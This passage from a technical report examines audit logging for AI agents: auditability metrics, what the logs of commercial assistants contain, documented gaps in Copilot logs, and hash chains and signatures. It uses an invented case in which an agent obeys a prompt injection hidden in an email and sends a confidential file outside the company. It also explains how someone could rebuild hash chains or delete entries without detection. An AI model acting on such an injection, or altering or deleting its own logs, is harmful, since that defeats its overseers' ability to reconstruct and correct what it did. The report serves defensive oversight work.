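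Many sign-in systems can issue an assistant a separate token that identifies both the employee and the application. A service that receives the token can then log both instead of the employee's name alone. It still can't distinguish two sessions of the same assistant, so the harness has to record which session and tool call used the token.

A shared account hides which employee an agent was working for. Suppose 40 employees use an agent that opens the order database as "purchasing-agent". The database log shows 15 reads in one minute, all from that account, with no employee's name. The harness can identify the employee in each session, so it should record that employee for every call and pass the call identifier to the database. If the database can't store the identifier, an auditor has to match entries by time. At 15 reads a minute, a clock error of four seconds can lead the auditor to attribute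 a read to the wrong employee.

In both cases the log should contain a fingerprint of the credential, such as a hash, and never the credential itself. Otherwise anyone who can read the log can use the credential. The log should also list the permissions the credential carried. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent working under a user or service account inherits more access than any single task needs. With that list, an investigator can see what else the agent could have reached.

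OpenTelemetry's agent spans have fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation, but none for the user or the credential. The version is worth recording because an update can change an agent's instructions and tools.

Chains become longer when agents delegate. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which picks a third-party skill, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not A's part in it or how B came to use that skill. Aegis also captures the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain above them. To record that chain, each agent would have to pass the identifier of the original request to the next one, and agents from different makers have no common format for doing so.

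Even a complete chain can mislead when agents serve several users from shared memory. Nian and colleagues cite work in which such agents applied material from one user's work to another's, with no attacker involved. The chain for such an action would correctly lead to the second user, who had never seen the material. Only the read record would show where the material came from.

### Five dimensions and three measures

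Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor must be able to state at the end: what the action was, in what context it happened, whether it complied with a given policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from tampering. Each part of this verdict corresponds to one dimension of auditability:

- Action recoverability: the record contains the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them.
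- Lifecycle coverage: the record shows the stages around each action, such as blocks, retries, approvals and handovers.
- Policy checkability: a program can decide from the record whether the agent followed a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the record leads back from the action to whoever started it.
- Evidence integrity: nobody can alter the record unnoticed. The paper ranks four levels of protection, which belong with the protection of logs.

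Any of the five can fail while the others hold. For example, a log may record every action and stage but omit the name of the employee who made the request.

Three of the paper's measures are simple enough to calculate by hand. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity (RF) is the share of necessary fields that the record preserves, averaged over the actions it contains. Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) is the share of phases that the record shows, where a phase is an unbroken run of steps of the same kind.

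Suppose the quotation agent carries out the following session, and each action needs four fields.

| Action | Phase | In the log | Fields preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's record | Reading | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Read the price list | Reading | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Try to send a quotation, blocked | First attempt | No | None |
| Manager approves a new draft | Approval | No | None |
| Send the new draft | Sending | Yes | 2 of 4 |

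The log contains three of the five actions and shows two of the four phases, so:

ACR = 3/5 = 0.60

RF = (4/4 + 4/4 + 2/4) / 3 = 0.83

LPC = 2/4 = 0.50

Record fidelity is misleadingly high here because it leaves out the two missing actions and its average gives reading a price list as much weight as sending the email that left the company. Coverage can also mislead, since a log that lists every tool call by name but omits all the arguments has perfect coverage and almost no fidelity. A company should therefore look at the measures together and check the entries for outgoing messages separately.

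The action coverage rate is also hard to measure in practice, because an auditor can't count the actions missing from a log by reading that log. The true total has to come from a test session in which someone knows every action, or from a second capture point such as the mail server. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what score is good enough.

### One missing field can make a rule undecidable

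Nian and colleagues use the term "structural policies" for rules precise enough for a program to check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking a record against such a rule can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record lacks the information to decide. Their proposition is that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable no matter how many events the log holds.

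The proof takes one step. A program can't decide the rule without every field the rule refers to, and more entries of the same kind don't supply a field that all of them lack. Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, but it has serious consequences because the log format chosen before the agent goes into use determines which rules anyone can check later.

To check the rule "no outside message after reading a confidential file", a program needs the order of events, the recipient's address and the file's sensitivity label. If the log omits the label, it might show only that an agent opened a file at 2:10 p.m. and emailed an outsider at 2:12. The agent broke the rule if the file was confidential, but not if it was a public brochure. The log would be the same in both cases, and more entries without labels wouldn't show which one happened.

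In practice, missing labels leave fewer sessions undecidable than the proposition suggests, but those sessions are the only ones that could have broken the rule. For example, an agent might open files in 1,000 sessions. In 900 it sends nothing outside the company, and in 60 it sends outside messages only before opening the first file. Taken literally, the paper's definition makes all 1,000 undecidable because a required field is missing. If the log of outgoing messages is complete, a program could clear those 960 without any labels. It couldn't decide any of the remaining 40, in which a message followed a file.

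The harness should copy a file's confidentiality label into the log when the agent reads the file, because someone may change the label before it is looked up. The read record in the earlier supplier-email example lacks this label. Its trust label shows who could have written the price agreement, but not how confidential the agreement is.

Some rules can't be checked from the records, even when every field is present. For example, "Don't disclose anything that could identify the customer" requires a judgement about meaning. Nian and colleagues list such rules as an open problem.

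### What 617 findings show about audit quality

Nian and colleagues surveyed six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. They used their scanner, Agent Audit, which examines code and settings without running the agent. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept input from the model without checking it.

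The survey found many possible security weaknesses in the code of well-known agent projects. These could plausibly affect auditing, because if an attacker can control a tool through unchecked input, the tool's records may be unreliable too. The survey didn't test this, since the scanner didn't examine any logs from running agents. The number of findings also doesn't indicate whether a project keeps a log, what share of actions it records, or whether it records approvals.

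The count of 617 findings is also uncertain, because the scanner placed only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and automatically classified 615 of them, about 90%, as likely false positives. Most of those reflected permissions that OpenClaw grants its extensions by design. That rate may not apply to the six projects, which were scanned with an older version, but it is a reason to doubt the paper's claim that 617 is a "conservative" lower bound. The six projects are also mostly research software, one is a benchmark, and none is a commercial office assistant.

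A direct test would be to run an agent through a session with known actions, including a blocked attempt and an approval, and calculate the three measures from its log. A company could do this with its own assistant in an afternoon.

### The action record of the supplier-email example

The invented session had three tool calls. Suppose the company's mail system labels attachments when they arrive, the harness copies the labels, and the assistant has a separate token issued in the employee's name.

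| Field | Tool call 1 | Tool call 2 | Tool call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by | Model call 1 | Model call 2 | Model call 3 |
| Tool | Fetch messages | Fetch attachments | Send mail |
| Arguments | Identifier of the thread | Identifiers of 2 attachments | Outside address; identifier of the price agreement; short text |
| Policy decision | Allowed: own mailbox | Allowed: own mailbox | Allowed: settings permit sending without asking |
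| Approval | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Started | 10:02:08 | 10:02:35 | 10:03:02 |
| Finished | 10:02:11 | 10:02:38 | 10:03:05 |
| Result | 12 messages | 2 attachments | Accepted by mail server, message 8841 |
| Sensitivity label | Internal | Schedule internal, price agreement confidential | Confidential |
| Earlier attempts | None | None | None |
| User and agent | Employee; assistant, version 6 | Employee; assistant, version 6 | Employee; assistant, version 6 |
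| Credential | Assistant's token for her, fingerprint 5d1e | Same | Same |

In the mail log, message 8841 appeared to come from the employee. The shared identifier connects it to a tool call, and the token shows that the assistant sent it.

The read record doesn't show whether the whole price agreement left the company or only the part the model received. The arguments of the mail tool call show that the tool attached the agreement by its identifier, so the whole file was sent. The size of the message in the mail log can confirm this.

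An auditor can now tell whether the rule about confidential files was broken. The assistant finished fetching a confidential file at 10:02:38 and began sending it to an outside address at 10:03:02, which broke the rule. The policy check allowed the call because the settings did not include the rule. The "not required" under approval means the harness never asked the employee, so nothing in the session suggests that she agreed to the email.

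The chain of identity leads from the mail server through the mail tool and the assistant to the employee, who had asked only for a summary. It doesn't include the person who wrote the hidden instruction, because nobody had delegated anything to them. The only clue to that person is the address in the arguments of the third tool call, which an auditor can trace to message 9 in the read record.

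## What the logs of commercial assistants contain and omit

A company that buys a ready-made assistant depends on the log its vendor supplies. Vendors change these logs several times a year, so a description of a log is reliable only for the date it was written.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. If a company has auditing turned on, each use of Copilot adds a record called CopilotInteraction to the company's audit log. One record usually covers one prompt and the response to it. Microsoft explains the record's fields in undated documentation, described here as it stood in February 2026.

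The most useful field for an audit is AccessedResources, which lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed to answer the prompt. Each item can have these parts:

| Part | What it holds | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ID, name and address | Identifier, readable name and location | Find the original |
| Sensitivity label | Identifier of the item's confidentiality label | Check rules about confidential files |
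| Action | Commonly read, create or modify | Separate reading from writing |
| Status | Success or failure | Separate attempts from completed actions |
| Policy details | The policy that blocked or restricted access | See which rule stopped Copilot |
| XPIADetected | Whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in the item | Pick out suspicious items |

The earlier rule about confidential files was impossible to check without this label. The prompt-injection flag is weaker evidence, because "False" means only that Microsoft's detector found nothing, and the documentation doesn't give the detector's error rate.

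Microsoft defines these items as resources that Copilot "accessed in response to the user's request", which could mean either found or supplied sources. It lists no version number, hash or amount of text supplied for them. The common actions also don't include sending, so an auditor would look for outgoing messages in the mail log.

A separate field, Messages, holds an identifier for each prompt and response instead of its text. It also shows which message was the prompt and whether Microsoft's software detected a jailbreak attempt in the prompt. Other fields record the application, the agent and its version, the model, and any plugins. The plugin value BingWebSearch shows that Copilot used the public web.

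The text of Copilot conversations is stored in the employee's mailbox, in compliance records that ordinary mail programs don't display. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, published on 22 August 2025, describes retrieving some of these records. Several responses had blank previews, but the records contained the full text in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. An investigator who relied on the previews could wrongly conclude that Copilot had given no answer.

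Microsoft also directs administrators of Copilot Cowork to the activity explorer in its compliance portal, which can display prompts and responses. Copilot Cowork is a separate product from Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

### Transcripts of Claude sessions

Anthropic sells two agents that can work with files on an employee's computer: Claude Cowork for office tasks and Claude Code for programming. Customers on its Enterprise plan can export records through an interface called the Compliance API, which did not cover Cowork at first. Anthropic's support page *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, as archived on 31 March 2026, stated that the audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity. It told companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

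Some customers kept Cowork off. Syracuse University had disabled it for everyone and considered the missing logs its most critical concern, according to the university's page *Claude Cowork* (May 2026 or earlier). Conversation history was stored only on each user's own computer.

By August 2026 Anthropic had added transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions to its Compliance API, in beta. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* listed some exclusions: Claude Code on the web, Claude Code used through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* covered more products, including add-ins for Microsoft and Google office programs, but still excluded Claude Code sessions in the cloud, and local sessions under a zero-data-retention arrangement.

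For sessions on an employee's computer, Anthropic's servers save each request on arrival. This is a fifth place to capture an agent's activity, besides the harness, gateway, operating system and receiving service. The saved requests give a good view of what the model received but don't show what happened on the computer.

The transcripts do include text returned by tools, which makes them a much more useful record of what the assistant read than Copilot's list of files. By default, the export cuts off each piece of text at 10,000 bytes, but the customer can request up to about 1 MiB. If the mail tool in the invented supplier-email example returned all 12 messages as one text, with 2,500 bytes per message, the default export would end after the fourth message and omit the hidden instruction in the ninth. The export marks the text as truncated, so an investigator who noticed the mark could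 request the rest.

Several things are missing however much text the customer requests:

- the system prompt, tool descriptions and settings of MCP servers
- the model's thinking
- images and PDFs
- web search results, although the search query remains
- the source citations attached to an answer

A prompt injection hidden in a tool's description or in an image could therefore affect a session without its text appearing in the transcript.

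An assistant message marked "client_asserted" in a transcript came from the employee's software as part of the conversation history. Anthropic could not match it to a response it had captured, so the message doesn't prove what Claude wrote. Messages from the same model call share one timestamp, so their order in the export is more reliable than their times.

In a training course for administrators, as of November 2026, Anthropic warns that transcripts of sessions on employees' computers exist only for periods when the Compliance API was on, so the customer has to turn it on before an incident. The separate audit log can't replace missing transcripts because, as Anthropic described it in September 2026, it records events such as sign-ins, file uploads and new conversations but not the content of chats.

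### Cowork's OpenTelemetry export

Cowork can also send events to the customer's own log server as they happen, using OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, current versions send only metadata unless an administrator turns on content. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*, an undated page about running the desktop app with models hosted by other companies, lists five categories of content:

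| Category | What it adds |
|---|---|
| userPrompts | The employee's prompts |
| assistantResponses | The model's responses |
| toolDetails | The arguments of tool calls |
| toolContent | The output of tools |
| rawApiBodies | Complete requests to the model and its complete responses |

Some older versions of the app send prompts, responses and tool arguments unless someone changes the setting, so two employees at the same company may produce different logs until both have updated. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, also as of November 2026, adds that sessions started on the web or in the mobile app send only metadata, whatever the setting.

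Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether this export can include the text that tools return to Cowork. *Telemetry and egress* lists the toolContent category and doesn't exclude Cowork. The comparison table in *Retrieve session transcripts* lists only metadata, such as size and success, for Cowork's tool results, whereas for Claude Code it lists an optional setting to include content. The category may work only for Claude Code sessions in the desktop app, but neither page confirms this. A customer can check whether Cowork's tool text is included by turning the category on, asking Cowork to read a file containing a made-up phrase, and searching the export for that phrase.

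Tool arguments are useful even without the results because they can include the address to which an agent sent an email, but they may be incomplete. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation, the export shortens any string over 512 characters and limits the arguments to about 4,000 characters in total, so an email address would fit but a long message would be cut off.

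The export also records whether each tool call was accepted or rejected, and whether the user or a setting made the decision. The OpenTelemetry tool span has no field for this, and the transcript documentation doesn't mention one either. A company that uses Cowork therefore needs the transcripts to see what the model read and the export to see approvals. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, an undated announcement, mentions a shared account identifier for matching the two.

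Events from one session can easily end up in the wrong order because their sequence numbers restart when the session resumes after a break. The June documentation described a counter that kept rising throughout a session, so a script written to match it could now sort events incorrectly.

Suppose an agent emails an outsider in the morning, which is logged as event 30. After the session resumes that afternoon, the agent opens a confidential file, which is logged as event 12. Sorting by number puts the file before the email, so it looks as though the agent could have leaked the file. Anthropic now advises customers to sort by time and use the sequence number only for events with the same timestamp.

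### ChatGPT Enterprise

An 11 December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* announced that the ChatGPT Compliance API had become part of a Compliance Logs Platform. The platform usually provides log files within minutes of the events. Each file covers a fixed period and cannot be changed afterwards. According to OpenAI's undated *Compliance API documentation*, the platform is available only on the Enterprise and Edu plans. Only a workspace owner can grant access to the messages in conversations.

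Elastic, a company whose search software imports these logs, describes their contents in undated documentation with sample events from July 2026. Three kinds of log matter most for office work. The conversation log records the messages and the model and tools used. The application log records requests to connected services, such as a document store, any items those services returned, and the user and conversation involved. The log for custom agents records their runs, their use of memory and their calls to connected services.

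According to Elastic's summary, ChatGPT's logs contain the conversation and at least some of what connected services returned. These returned items may differ from what the model read if the harness shortened or dropped some of them. It is also unclear from the summary how much of each item's text the logs keep.

OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, according to Elastic. After a delay as long as the one in the Australian incident, a ChatGPT customer would have only the copies it had already made.

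### Gemini in Google Workspace

Google records the use of its Gemini assistant in several logs. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* (as of May 2026) describes one of them, which records who used Gemini, when, in which application and for what kind of action, such as summarising an email thread. The listed attributes don't include the prompt, the response or the names of files Gemini read, although Google notes that the list isn't complete. Customers have been able to export this log through an API since 1 July 2025, according to Google's *Access Gemini Audit logs using the Reporting API* (2025).

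Since June 2024, the log of Google Drive, the company's document store, has included an "item content accessed" event for each file that Gemini reads to answer a request (Google, 2024). In September 2025, Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced a similar event for email, "message content accessed". On 3 September 2026, Google (2026) added logs for Gemini Notebook, which record the user, the network address and the resource involved.

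An investigator may have to match these logs by employee and time. That works if an employee makes one request in ten minutes and Drive logs eight reads just afterwards. If the employee makes three requests within one minute, the investigator can't tell from the times alone which request led to which read.

The Gemini log does have one field that helps establish what an employee asked for. Its event category can be "inactive", meaning Google doesn't consider the user to have been actively engaging with Gemini then. An investigator who sees this value should be cautious about assuming that the employee requested the action.

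### The products compared

| Log and date of its description | What the assistant read | Prompts and responses | Text returned by tools | Actions and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit record, February 2026 | List of items, with labels | Identifiers only; text in the mailbox | Not listed | Read, create or modify; blocks by policy; no approval field listed |
| Claude session transcripts, November 2026 | Text in the requests, with exclusions | Yes | Yes, 10,000 bytes per text by default | Tool calls; no approval field listed |
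| Claude Cowork telemetry, November 2026 | Connected folders; file paths if turned on | If turned on, for sessions started in the desktop app | Documentation conflicts | Tool calls and approvals; arguments if turned on |
| ChatGPT Enterprise logs, mid-2026 | Items returned by connected services | Yes | Items returned; amount of text unclear | Requests to connected services; approvals unclear |
| Gemini in Workspace logs, 2024 to 2026 | Events in the Drive and Gmail logs | Not listed | Not listed | Type of action; no approval field listed |

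The Claude transcripts come closest to a full copy of what the model read. Copilot's and Gemini's logs mostly contain pointers to documents, so customers of those products depend on the document store having kept old versions.

### Two cases where Microsoft's logs were incomplete

A log can also lack entries that it should contain according to its documentation. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on the audit log when he happened to notice that Copilot sometimes returned a file's content while the log had no entry naming the file. He then found that a user could cause this deliberately, and reported the problem to Microsoft.

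In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman describes what followed. Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. He asked about a CVE number, the public identifier normally given to security flaws. Microsoft replied that it assigns one when customers have to take action, whereas this fix would reach them automatically. It had classed the flaw as "important" rather than "critical".

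On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers. He objected that some customers rely on the log for legal compliance or as evidence in court. His article appeared on 19 August. According to a later update, Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and reported the same problem about a year earlier.

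Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for protecting future records, since customers had nothing to install. But the fix couldn't restore entries that were already missing, and customers who didn't know about the flaw had no reason to doubt their logs. Korman didn't measure how often entries went missing by chance, so his statement that companies' logs were "probably wrong" goes further than his evidence. Still, if a file is missing from a Copilot log from before 18 August 2025, an investigator can't conclude that Copilot never read it.

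On 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros reported that it had tested the fix with one request and that the audit record named the files. This is encouraging, but one successful request can't rule out an intermittent fault.

Datadog, a monitoring company, found a different gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (10 March 2026) reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log omitted four kinds of event that Microsoft had documented, covering administrators' changes to an agent's sign-in, logging, sharing and publication. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have weakened its protection without leaving a record.

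Microsoft confirmed the problem, rated it important and fixed it in early October. In November, Datadog repeated its test and found that two of the four events were missing again. By January, one of them sometimes appeared. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but Datadog reported at publication that both events were still unreliable. Different test conditions may explain the conflicting results, but a customer can't tell from outside which result applies to its own agents.

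### A coverage test for customers

Datadog's method of testing logs works for any of these products. Datadog researchers created a new agent, performed actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, and checked the log after 30 minutes and again after 24 hours. A customer can do the same with a test account, a few harmless files, and an outside mailbox it controls.

The tester needs proof, independent of the log, that the assistant read each file. One way to get it is to put a different made-up phrase, such as "copper heron 41", near the end of each file and ask the assistant a question that only the phrase answers. If the phrase appears in the answer, the model received that part of the file.

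The list of actions should resemble the company's real work and include reading a shared document, an email and an attachment, searching a folder, sending a message to the test mailbox, and trying something that a policy will block. The tester writes down when each action happened and whether it was on the desktop, on the web or on a phone, because the log's coverage may differ between them. A day later, the tester exports the log and looks for each action. Google's search page shows only the last seven days by default, so the date filter is worth checking before counting an event as missing.

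An invented test might produce these results:

| Action | Performed | In the log | Missing from the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a shared document | 30 | 30 | Version |
| Read an email | 30 | 30 | None |
| Read an attachment | 30 | 24 | Sensitivity label |
| Send a message to the test mailbox | 30 | 30 | Recipient |
| Try to open a blocked file | 30 | 0 | No entries |

The log contains 114 of the 150 actions, so its action coverage rate is 76%. The separate rows are more useful than the total because they show that this log would not help the company investigate a blocked attempt, and that the company would need the mail server's log to find out who received a message. The tester should also look for log entries that match nothing on the list of actions, since a log that names files the assistant never opened can mislead an investigator too.

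The repetitions are meant to catch intermittent faults like those Korman and Datadog found. If a log misses one event in ten at random, a tester who makes five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing them all logged (0.9⁵ = 0.59) and missing the fault. It takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5% (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). Most of the testing can be scripted, and it is worth repeating after each major update because two of Copilot Studio's events disappeared again within weeks of Microsoft's fix.

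## Protecting the log: tampering, privacy and retention

A log that passes a coverage test can still be wrong later because someone has changed it. In the supplier-email example, the administrator who let the assistant send mail without asking might want to change the log to show that the employee approved the email. An intruder might delete the entries that show how they got in. If an agent can write to the disk that holds its own log, a prompt injection could make it alter or delete entries too.

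### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on every entry before it. Write e(i) for the i-th entry and H for the hash function. With each entry, the log stores

h(i) = H(h(i-1), e(i)),

which is the hash of the previous hash and the new entry together. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h(0).

This example uses three consecutive entries from the supplier-email session, with invented hashes. After the incident, the administrator changes the second entry from "approval not required" to "approved by the employee". An auditor then recalculates the hash chain from the start.

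| Entry | Content | Stored hash | Auditor's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| e(1) | Fetched 2 attachments | 4be0 | 4be0 |
| e(2) | Sent the price agreement, "approved by the employee" | a91c | 63d7 |
| e(3) | Gave the employee the summary | 0f58 | c2b4 |

The first mismatch is at the second entry, so the auditor knows the alteration starts there. The third entry also fails, although nobody changed it, because its hash depends on the second.

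### What a hash chain cannot show

The formula is public, so the administrator can do the same calculation as the auditor. If he replaces a91c with 63d7 and 0f58 with c2b4, the chain is consistent again. A computer can rebuild a chain of thousands of entries in about a second. Only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 0f58, can tell that the log has changed.

Deleting entries from the end is easier still, because the remaining entries form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the chain exposed changes to an entry's time, tool or arguments but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format for agents, proposes ending each session with a closing entry that records the number of entries. If the closing entry is missing, either the agent crashed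 or someone deleted the end of the log, and the chain alone can't show which.

A hash chain also can't reveal events that never reached the log. When Microsoft's Copilot log omitted the names of files in 2025, a hash chain over that log would have passed every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype log for agents and states that completeness is not one of its goals. The paper suggests that special hardware could one day prove that the recording software is running unmodified, which would make it harder to bypass. For now, the practical check is to compare the log with a second one, such as the mail server's.

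### Signatures, separate storage and outside anchoring

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature for a log entry, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the administrator can't reach the secret key, he could still rebuild the hashes but not the signatures.

*AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft format, has the log's operator sign the entries, so an agent can't forge its own history. Sharif's draft lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records, but recommends an independent recorder with its own key for all other agents.

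Separate storage means sending each entry immediately to a system with different administrators, ideally one that doesn't allow changes. Someone who wanted to remove the 10:03 email from the log would need access to both systems. Comparing the two copies would also reveal entries deleted from the end of the log, because the second copy would be longer.

In outside anchoring, the company regularly sends its log's latest hash to a third party, who records when it arrived. The hash is 32 bytes long and reveals almost nothing about the entries. If the company later rewrites entries the hash covers, the new hashes won't match the third party's copy. The company can still change entries added since the last anchor without being detected. For example, if it anchors at 10:00 and 10:05, it could remove the entry for a 10:03 email at 10:04.

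Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to keep the anchor. They consider a hash chain with unchangeable storage sufficient for an internal audit, and say that two companies that already trust the same timestamping service can use that. They recommend a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust. At the fees and exchange rate they assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

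They also tested what each layer detects by tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those made to the final entry. In their design, each entry stores the hash of the one before it, so no later entry can expose a change to the last one. Hashing each batch of 100 entries together exposed these changes too. Only anchoring exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log, each valid by itself, and shows them to different people.

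Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels. The weaknesses in the last column follow from how each level works.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed | Everything |
| 1, append-only | The storage refuses deletions and reordering | Depends on trusting whoever runs the storage |
| 2, hash-chained | A changed entry breaks the later links | Whoever controls the whole log can rebuild it |
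| 3, signed | An outsider can verify entries without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the key can sign a false version |

The scale has no level for anchoring and doesn't consider where the signing key is stored. A log kept on the same server as its key would reach level 3, although one intruder could rewrite and re-sign all of it. For most companies, a hash-chained log with a second copy under different administrators is probably better protection.

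### What the protection costs

Published measurements range from microseconds to milliseconds, mainly because they cover different amounts of work. They include results for the systems above and for the prototypes in *AuditWeave* (2026), *Proof of Execution* (2026) and *Authenticated Workflows* (2026).

| Source | Work timed | Time | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues, on Aegis | Full check before a tool call, with a network round trip | 8.3 ms median; 23.1 ms at the 99th percentile | 1,000 consecutive calls |
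| *Proof of Execution* | Policy decision and sealed record | About 2.7 ms | Prototype with a fairly simple policy |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event | 47.6 µs median | 10,000 synthetic events, 30 runs, one Apple computer |
| *AuditWeave* | Recording one event | 22.4 µs | 10,000 events, one processor core |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Creating one signature | About 102 µs | 8-core machine |

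The 8.3 ms is for Aegis, the gateway that Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) presented in *AEGIS*. It covers reading the arguments, scanning them for signs of risk and applying the company's rules, so most of it is time spent checking a call before it runs. An employee wouldn't notice it, since a model call usually takes a second or more.

Hash-chained logging took a total of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event in the Agent Flight Recorder paper's measurements. Shah and Kathrotia cite these totals as a second figure, but describe them as the amount that hash-chained logs add, and the same description appears in the paper's abstract. Plain logging without any protection took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The chain itself added about 42 microseconds, but a faster way of encoding the entries offset some of that. About one event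 in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the software had to prepare and sign an anchor.

For a company with 400,000 log events a day, protecting the log would add about two minutes of computing time, mostly for preparing the anchors, and 0.1 GB of storage compared with plain logging. This overhead is too small to justify leaving a log unprotected. Having another model inspect each action takes far longer, at 150 to 500 ms per check in *Authenticated Workflows*.

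### Finding the right entry

A log has to be searchable as well as intact. In September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues published tests in which they planted failures in synthetic logs and then searched for them. In one scenario, a document with a hidden instruction led an agent to take a harmful action, and the investigator had to find the policy check on that action.

A text search of a plain log for words such as "guardrail" returned 79 matches, only one of which was the right check. Searching a named field for the exact rule returned only that entry. A text search to find out whether another agent had delegated the action returned 13 matches, one of them correct. The difference was smaller in a second scenario, in which an agent acted on the wrong system: the text search returned two matches and the field search returned one.

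The direction of the result is believable, but a company can infer little about its own logs from the size of the gap. The researchers invented the scenarios, wrote the queries and ran each test once. They also used a broad text search, which a patient investigator would have narrowed. The improvement came from the named fields, so a company could get most of it without a hash chain.

### How much survives when logs are missing

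Sometimes an auditor has no log to work from, because nobody turned logging on or another company kept the log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes a way to recover some of the missing information from the agents' text. As each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern set by that agent's secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part.

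Nian and colleagues report tests with groups of four to six agents. The method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens, the word fragments that models produce, to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, accuracy fell to 21.5 to 24.5%, while other methods reached at most 4.2%. Random guessing would be right 17 to 25% of the time. The other methods scored far below that, which suggests that the measure requires more than naming the right agent, but a result near 24% is still too low to justify blaming anyone.

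The method works only if someone built it in before the text was written, and it can identify who wrote the text but not what else they did. In the supplier-email example, it might confirm that the assistant wrote the summary, but it would provide no evidence about the price agreement. An investigator would do better to start with the mail server for that.

### The dispute over content

The supplier-email case provides the main argument for keeping everything. The case depends on the stored text of message 9, because the employee's mail program doesn't display the hidden instruction. If the message disappeared from her mailbox, a log without content would show that the assistant had read something and then sent a file, but not why.

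The same log would hold her prompts, her colleagues' sick notes, salary figures and any password that someone pasted into an email. This information is spread over many systems with different permissions, but a full log puts it all in one place, so an intruder would only need to reach the log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

Some designs therefore leave content out of the log. Sharif prohibits raw inputs and outputs in audit records and stores hashes instead, including one of each tool call's arguments. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the arguments but exclude the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

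Leaving out the arguments makes forwarding much harder to audit. In Sharif's format, the entry for the third tool call would show that a mail tool ran and succeeded, but it would have a 64-character hash in place of the recipient. An auditor could not tell from that log whether the assistant had broken the rule about sending confidential files outside the company. Sharif allows companies to keep the raw data in a separate, restricted system, and anyone investigating a leak would need that data.

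Hashing also doesn't fully hide a value, because anyone with the hash can test guesses against it. If the only argument is one of 100,000 customer numbers, a laptop can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers in the log. These include a secret key in the calculation, so nobody can test guesses without the key.

Redaction, which removes names, addresses and card numbers before saving, can destroy evidence too. A redaction program would probably remove the outside email address in message 9. Replacing each address with its keyed hash would be better, because the investigator could still see that the address in message 9 matched the recipient of the price agreement. The log could also keep the domain to show that the address was outside the company.

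### Keeping events longer than text

A reasonable compromise is to store the events and the text separately, with different access and different lifetimes. An invented policy might look like this:

| | Events | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Times, tools, identities, outcomes, labels, domains, keyed hashes | Prompts, retrieved content, arguments, results |
| Access | Security team | A named investigator, for one session, with a second person's approval |
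| Kept for | 12 months | 90 days, or longer for sessions under investigation |

The system should log every opening of the text store. The 90-day retention period is a judgement about how late incidents come to light, and would only just have covered the 12-week delay in the Australian case. The sources of an assistant's saved memories have to be kept longer.

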